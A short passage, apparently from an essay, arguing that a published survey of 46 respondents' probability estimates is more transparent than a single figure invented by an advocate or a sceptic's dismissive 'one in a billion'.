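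The survey's probabilities are also guesses, but they come from 46 people who answered the same published question, and readers can see how the researchers chose those people. Readers have no such information about a figure that one advocate made up to support a policy, or about the "one in a billion" that a sceptic uses to dismiss the risk.
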